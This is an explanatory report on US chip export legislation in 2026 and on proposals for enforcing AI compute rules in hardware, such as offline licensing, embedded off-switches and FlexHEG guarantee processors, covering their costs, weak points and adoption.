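By July 2026 lawmakers had moved to add the Chip Security Act to the defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. China's government denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

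The year before, Nvidia had led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed another export measure from the defence bill. Its position was much weaker in late 2026. US prosecutors were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, had helped to smuggle Nvidia products to China. Reports then emerged of a relationship between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang has told Congress that he did not share sensitive information.

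At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang dropped his claim that there was no evidence of smuggling. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled," he said, blaming leaks along a "complicated and vast" supply chain. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three bills that day. Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the bills needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance pushed lawmakers to back a package that had been in preparation for months.

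Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the final text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. The Senate and the president would then have to approve it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the requirements have a good chance of becoming law.

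If it does so by the end of December 2026 and the June timetable is unchanged, Commerce's report will be due around July 2027, a proposed rule around September and the requirement by the end of that year. Commerce would have to consider stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and could take up to two more years to impose them. Foster told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he will introduce a stricter bill, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and could not connect until someone had verified it.

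## FlexHEG and other proposals for enforcing AI rules in hardware

The operating licence that Foster wants for advanced GPUs would, unlike a location check, need a way to stop a chip from working. Since 2024, people outside the chip industry have published designs for hardware that could enforce such a licence, or a more complicated rule such as a limit on the computing used to train an AI model. No chipmaker has adopted any of these designs. The most ambitious is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which would seal an AI chip in a tamper-protected enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip.

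*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, makes the general case for enforcing AI rules in hardware. They proposed building secure mechanisms into chips, or into the hardware next to them, to prevent or limit use by people who should not have the chips. The US government could then change an export rule through a software update. They argued that this would make export controls easier to enforce and reduce the need for broad ones, which cost US chipmakers sales.

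### Licences that run out

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, proposed offline licensing in the same month. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* how it would work. A licence is a short file that lets one chip do a fixed amount of computing. The licence provider, which could be a regulator, signs the file with a private key, and the chip checks the signature. A meter in the chip then counts the work, for example in clock cycles. Once the chip has used up its allowance, it slows down or stops until the owner loads another licence. The owner can carry the file to the chip by any means, so the chip needs no internet connection.

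Simple checks deal with the obvious ways to cheat. An owner can't forge a licence without the private key. The chip accepts only a licence with a higher number than the last one, so old licences can't be reused. Each licence also names the chip it is for, so it won't work on another. But an owner might still attack the meter or the circuit that slows the chip down.

Much of the technology needed for offline licensing already exists. Many modern GPUs count clock cycles, secure boot checks firmware signatures, and Intel sells licences that unlock some functions of its chips. James Petrie, who has worked on several hardware enforcement proposals, designed a version of offline licensing that needs only new firmware. It would be the quickest to introduce, but an attacker might have to defeat only one check to remove all the chip's restrictions.

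*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the licence check across the chip. Thousands of tiny security blocks would each control a small but essential function, such as addition or data routing. Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the chip powers on. It generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licence provider, and the provider signs the number to approve more use. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance and then subtracts one for every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the function it controls stops working and the chip's results become useless. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100.

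An attacker usually needs only one successful attack, but here must disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If that means altering 5,000 blocks, and each alteration has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, the chip survives with a probability of 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%. These odds hold only if the attacker has to bypass the blocks one at a time. A flaw in a shared design, or a stolen signing key, could let the attacker bypass all of them at once. To guard against this, Petrie proposes putting several different designs on each chip and requiring several parties to approve each licence.

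Petrie expects the blocks to be easy to add because chipmakers routinely buy finished circuit blocks from other companies. Fitting these blocks into a chip would be less routine than buying them, because they would sit inside thousands of the chip's own data paths, and a mistake in them could stop a customer's chip. Petrie acknowledges that they could complicate the physical design and would require substantial work from the chipmaker. They would also send about 10 kB of random numbers out of the chip, which could worry operators who keep a data centre offline to prevent leaks. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips should never have a kill switch, and these blocks would be one.

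### The parts of a FlexHEG

An off-switch gives the licence provider no information about what the chip is doing. FlexHEG, a concept from the researcher David Dalrymple, would supply that information. The UK research agency ARIA commissioned a three-part report on it, published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out the engineering.

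The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor, much simpler than the AI chip it monitors. In the most secure version, it controls the only path by which data and instructions enter and leave the AI chip, so the owner can't bypass it. It also encrypts everything that leaves, so that only approved devices can read it. An H100 exchanges up to 900 billion bytes a second with neighbouring chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, so encrypting all of that traffic without a dedicated circuit would use about 3% of the chip's computing power.

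The owner's software would declare what the AI chip is calculating, and the guarantee processor could test the declaration by recalculating a random sample. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the processor fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. If an owner falsified 1,000 results and the processor rechecked 1 in 192 at random, its chance of missing all of them would be (191/192)^1,000, or about 0.5%. When the checks pass, the processor signs a short statement, for example that a model was trained with fewer than a certain number of operations. The owner can show the statement to a regulator or a rival government without revealing the model.

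The enclosure protects both processors from the owner. Cutting or drilling into its walls changes the electrical properties of a conductive mesh inside them. In the milder version, tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find later. In the stronger version, battery-powered sensors run at all times, and a breach wipes the keys or destroys the chip. Charged capacitors could destroy it with a surge of voltage, or a layer of nanothermite, which burns extremely hot, could melt the circuits.

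How strong the enclosure has to be depends on the opponent. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from *Secure, Governable Chips* that ranges from owners who hardly try to cheat, to those who cheat only if they can hide it, to those who don't care who notices. Signs of tampering that can't be hidden may be enough to deter the middle group, since an owner would have to open thousands of enclosures to gain much, but they wouldn't deter a state willing to break a treaty openly. Only four devices on sale have the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such enclosures, and Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably defeat even the best.

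Tamper-detecting enclosures are harder to use in AI data centres. A Blackwell GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out. Chips also fail often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,000 GPUs and stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected stops to hardware. Technicians can't repair a chip inside an enclosure they aren't allowed to open. If each enclosure had one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day. If each false alarm destroyed a $37,000 chip, the owner would lose about $1 million a day.

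Rival governments would have to trust the same device, so the guarantee processor's design would be public, and inspectors could take apart randomly chosen chips to check that they match it. The AI chip's own design could stay secret. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be acceptable, even if the overhead rose from 5% to 10%.

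The rules could change after the chip is sold. The guarantee processor would accept a new rule only if enough of the named parties had signed it, say five out of seven, so no government could impose one alone. To keep owners from refusing unwelcome updates, the chip could stop working unless it received a new licence every few months, which would specify the oldest version of the rules allowed. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the licence limited the amount of work the chip did instead of the time it ran, an owner could get around this by leaving chips idle and saving up their allowance.

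### Enforcing a cap on training

Suppose the agreed rule caps the training of any model at 10^26 operations. Each device starts with its memory wiped and its counter at zero, and the guarantee processor counts the AI chip's operations. Whenever the device sends data to another, it attaches a log of every device that has contributed and how many operations each has done. The receiving device adds new entries to its own log and, where both logs list the same device, keeps the higher number. The log's total is the number of operations used to produce the data, and the device halts the work when that total reaches the cap.

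The log keeps a separate entry for each device to prevent double counting. Suppose device A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. The true total is 3,000, but if the devices kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log instead lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A log for a million devices takes up about 30 MB, which is little compared with the gigabytes the chips already exchange.

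Data from outside is harder to handle because an owner could train a model up to the cap, save it, and load it into a new session disguised as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne would allow large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected it, or if a dated fingerprint showed that it had existed for, say, three months. With a three-month wait, reaching ten times the cap would take ten stages and nine waits, or more than two years.

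The rule would still have gaps. The log omits work whose output the owner discards, such as failed attempts to write training examples, even if discarding them improved the remaining examples. One compromised device could pass on results with a false log. More generally, Petrie and colleagues concede that a chip's calculations do not reveal the owner's purpose. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the owner means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

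### Firmware, retrofit or new silicon

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to AI chips. Their time estimates are rough, and for the 2 to 4 years in the table, they assume that the new parts fit easily into existing systems.

| Option | What changes | Time to deployment | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs on the server's main processor, using confidential computing | Shortest | Shows what ran but can't stop the owner from running something else |
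| Firmware | New code for processors already on the GPU or network card | 2–4 years | Can enforce rules, but skilled physical attacks may defeat it |
| Retrofit | A replacement network card or added device, with an enclosure | 2–4 years | Better, but easier to separate from the AI chip than built-in circuits |
| Integrated | New circuits in the AI chip or on its board | 3.7–7.9 years | Best |

The longest estimate is one to four years for chipmakers to add the circuits to all leading designs, plus 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of the most advanced AI work. If chipmakers began work in December 2026, both stages would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs in large-scale use by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies were planning.

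Outsiders could probably make the most progress with the network card, which carries data between servers. Data-centre owners can already swap it for another company's, as Amazon does on some of its Nvidia systems. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. The tasks they list add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, while DSIT estimated 200 to 300 engineer-years for a phone-class processor.

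That would be cheap for a chip project, but it would produce only a prototype. The manufacturer has to sign the firmware, and outsiders cannot get an unfamiliar network card into a data centre without help from the companies that run its systems. The lower cost means outsiders need to raise less money, but they would still depend on Nvidia and its largest customers.

### A plan to lower the barriers

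*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, proposed a concentrated research effort to build convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 and so "lower the barriers to adoption" for hardware companies and for governments that might require the technology. The memo rated the components on a nine-step scale of technical readiness. Their ratings ranged from step 2, little more than an idea on paper, to step 6. The effort aimed to bring every component to at least step 7, a prototype working in real conditions.

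The memo also argued that FlexHEG would make chip registries, location checks and inspections unnecessary, because each device would itself enforce the rules. Eight months later, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, judged key parts of that vision probably infeasible for early versions. Nobody could justify fully trusting a device that had not been widely used, so inspectors would sometimes have to examine it. They would therefore still need a registry showing where the chips were and who owned them.

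Donors gave FlexHEG about $4 million, and its developers gave a demonstration in November 2024. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could cite a prototype that monitored a chip through detailed measurements of its power use. Such measurements are hard to fake, but the prototype was far from a sealed device that could check a training run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) still called FlexHEGs "conceptual" and recommended pursuing offline licensing in parallel. By comparison, the programme behind Morello, CHERI's prototype chip, had £70 million of public money and a willing chipmaker.

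The overview report relied on two incentives to bring FlexHEG closer to market. AI companies wanted to protect their models from theft, and US export rules announced in January 2025 required strict security in some foreign data centres. The US government said in May 2025 that it would rescind those rules, which left commercial demand as the main incentive.

By late 2026, no product included a FlexHEG, and reportedly no project to build one was still active. The lack of active projects is hard to confirm, because a team can work on an enclosure or a guarantee processor without calling it FlexHEG. Chipmakers have developed several of the components for other customers, including tamper-resistant chips and encrypted links between GPUs. Caliptra or OpenTitan could serve as a starting point for a guarantee processor, but nobody has combined these parts into a system that enforces a rule on its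 owner.

### Narrower designs

A 2024 RAND workshop leaned towards single-purpose mechanisms over a flexible system like FlexHEG. The research agenda by O'Gara and colleagues, which grew out of a different workshop that August, also treats the mechanisms separately. It covers licensing, location checks, proof of how someone trained a model, and proof of which chips were connected to each other. Hardware could also limit which chips connect to each other. Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set", in which chips leave the factory in a group and communicate at full speed only within it.

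A fixed set is appealing because its chips only have to refuse fast connections to chips outside the group, and do not have to analyse the owner's work. But an owner could split a training run between groups and exchange partial results over the slower links that remain, and researchers keep improving methods for training models this way. Replacing a broken chip also means letting a new one into the group. A narrow design like this might become useless before the next generation of chips, while the rules in a flexible system could be updated for new training methods.

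In its 2025 call for proposals, *New funding round on hardware enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy planned to give out $2 million to $10 million and preferred mechanisms that could be ready in one to five years through firmware or retrofits. It wanted prototypes of offline licensing that worked with current Nvidia hardware. It was also considering giving $2 million to $10 million to start an organisation that would produce working FlexHEGs in two to three years.

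Longview Philanthropy expected the mechanisms to be most useful against chip owners who would cheat only in secret. It thought ordinary companies could be checked without them and a determined state could probably defeat them. It cited Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining as a precedent, which is an awkward example because miners found ways around the limit. That history supports Longview's call for rigorous attempts to break any new mechanism.

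### Selling verification to chipmakers

Because it is hard to win support for a feature that only restricts chips, some advocates present verification as a commercial benefit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a government able to monitor exported chips might let companies sell them in more countries. They also suggest that chipmakers could use verification to enforce their own terms of service. For example, Nvidia's terms prohibit customers from building AI data centres with its cheaper gaming cards, but some have done so.

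AI developers may also want to prove how they trained a model. Petrie and Aarne describe how two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, use the security features of existing chips to produce a signed record of the training, which a customer could use to check that nobody had added a hidden flaw. CNAS notes that Google already verifies remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. The encryption that a FlexHEG needs would also make it harder to steal a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

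Most of these benefits come from attestation, which lets a developer prove that it followed a rule. The developer gains nothing from having the chip stop it from breaking one. Commercial demand could therefore lead manufacturers to build FlexHEG's verification features without its enforcement features. Petrie and colleagues accept verification alone as one option, and it may be enough for most AI companies.

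Even then, the added cost has to be small. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would normally tolerate an extra 1 to 2%, rising to 5% if a regulation required it and 20% if top decision-makers wanted the feature. They offer no survey or sales data for this. If the lowest figure is right, the second bloc's processor and a self-destructing enclosure would probably not be adopted until there is a treaty.

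### Lennart Heim's cautions

Lennart Heim, who researches how to govern AI through computing power, has warned against promoting such mechanisms prematurely. If a government required one before anyone had shown it to be secure, smugglers might be able to bypass it, and foreign buyers might become suspicious of every US chip. China's accusation against Nvidia in July 2025 supports his warning, since it drew on what US experts had said.

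O'Gara and colleagues answer that research only creates options, which governments can decline to use, and that hardware takes so long to develop that starting once the need is obvious would be too late. These are good reasons to fund prototypes, but they are a weaker defence of Petrie and colleagues' policy proposals, which include writing tamper protection into export rules and government purchasing before suitable standards exist.

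Heim also points to software alternatives. A cloud company can already see which customers rent thousands of GPUs and for how long, and a regulator could ask it for reports without changes to the chips. Petrie and colleagues largely agree, writing that simpler methods may make FlexHEGs unnecessary where governments trust each other enough. They base their case for FlexHEGs on agreements between rivals such as the US and China, where no cloud company would be a neutral source of reports.

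A third caution is that chips already sold will not have the feature. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grows about 2.3 times a year. If that growth continued and every new chip had the feature, older chips would supply about 8% of the total after three years (1/2.3^3). But they could still train any model they can train today, and better methods would let them train more capable ones. Retrofits would cover only chips whose owners agreed to install them.

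### People inside chip companies

All these designs need people who know how a commercial AI chip works, and much of that knowledge is secret. Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, for example, so Petrie and Aarne relied on outside reports that a major change takes three years. When Longview Philanthropy sought founders for a FlexHEG organisation, it particularly wanted people with industry experience in chip design, manufacturing and security.

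Another career route is to work inside a chipmaker. An engineer there can find out how much chip area and testing a feature would need, and can propose it while the next design can still change. Nvidia's confidential computing depended on such engineers, who got its circuits into the H100 at a late stage.

Tomlinson and colleagues found that many people help decide what goes into a chip. A newcomer might spend years on unrelated work before having any say. Someone who joins an AI chipmaker because they worry about AI may also help make faster chips, and so speed up what worries them. Work on attestation or firmware security reduces that conflict but doesn't remove it, because better security also helps sell the chips.

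Researchers at large cloud companies are in a similar position because their employers buy the chips. Microsoft's researchers, for example, gave Nvidia their requirements for a confidential GPU. University researchers can contribute too. Several of O'Gara's co-authors are academic specialists in hardware security, who can test whether an enclosure or a licensing scheme resists attack before anyone asks a chipmaker to build it.
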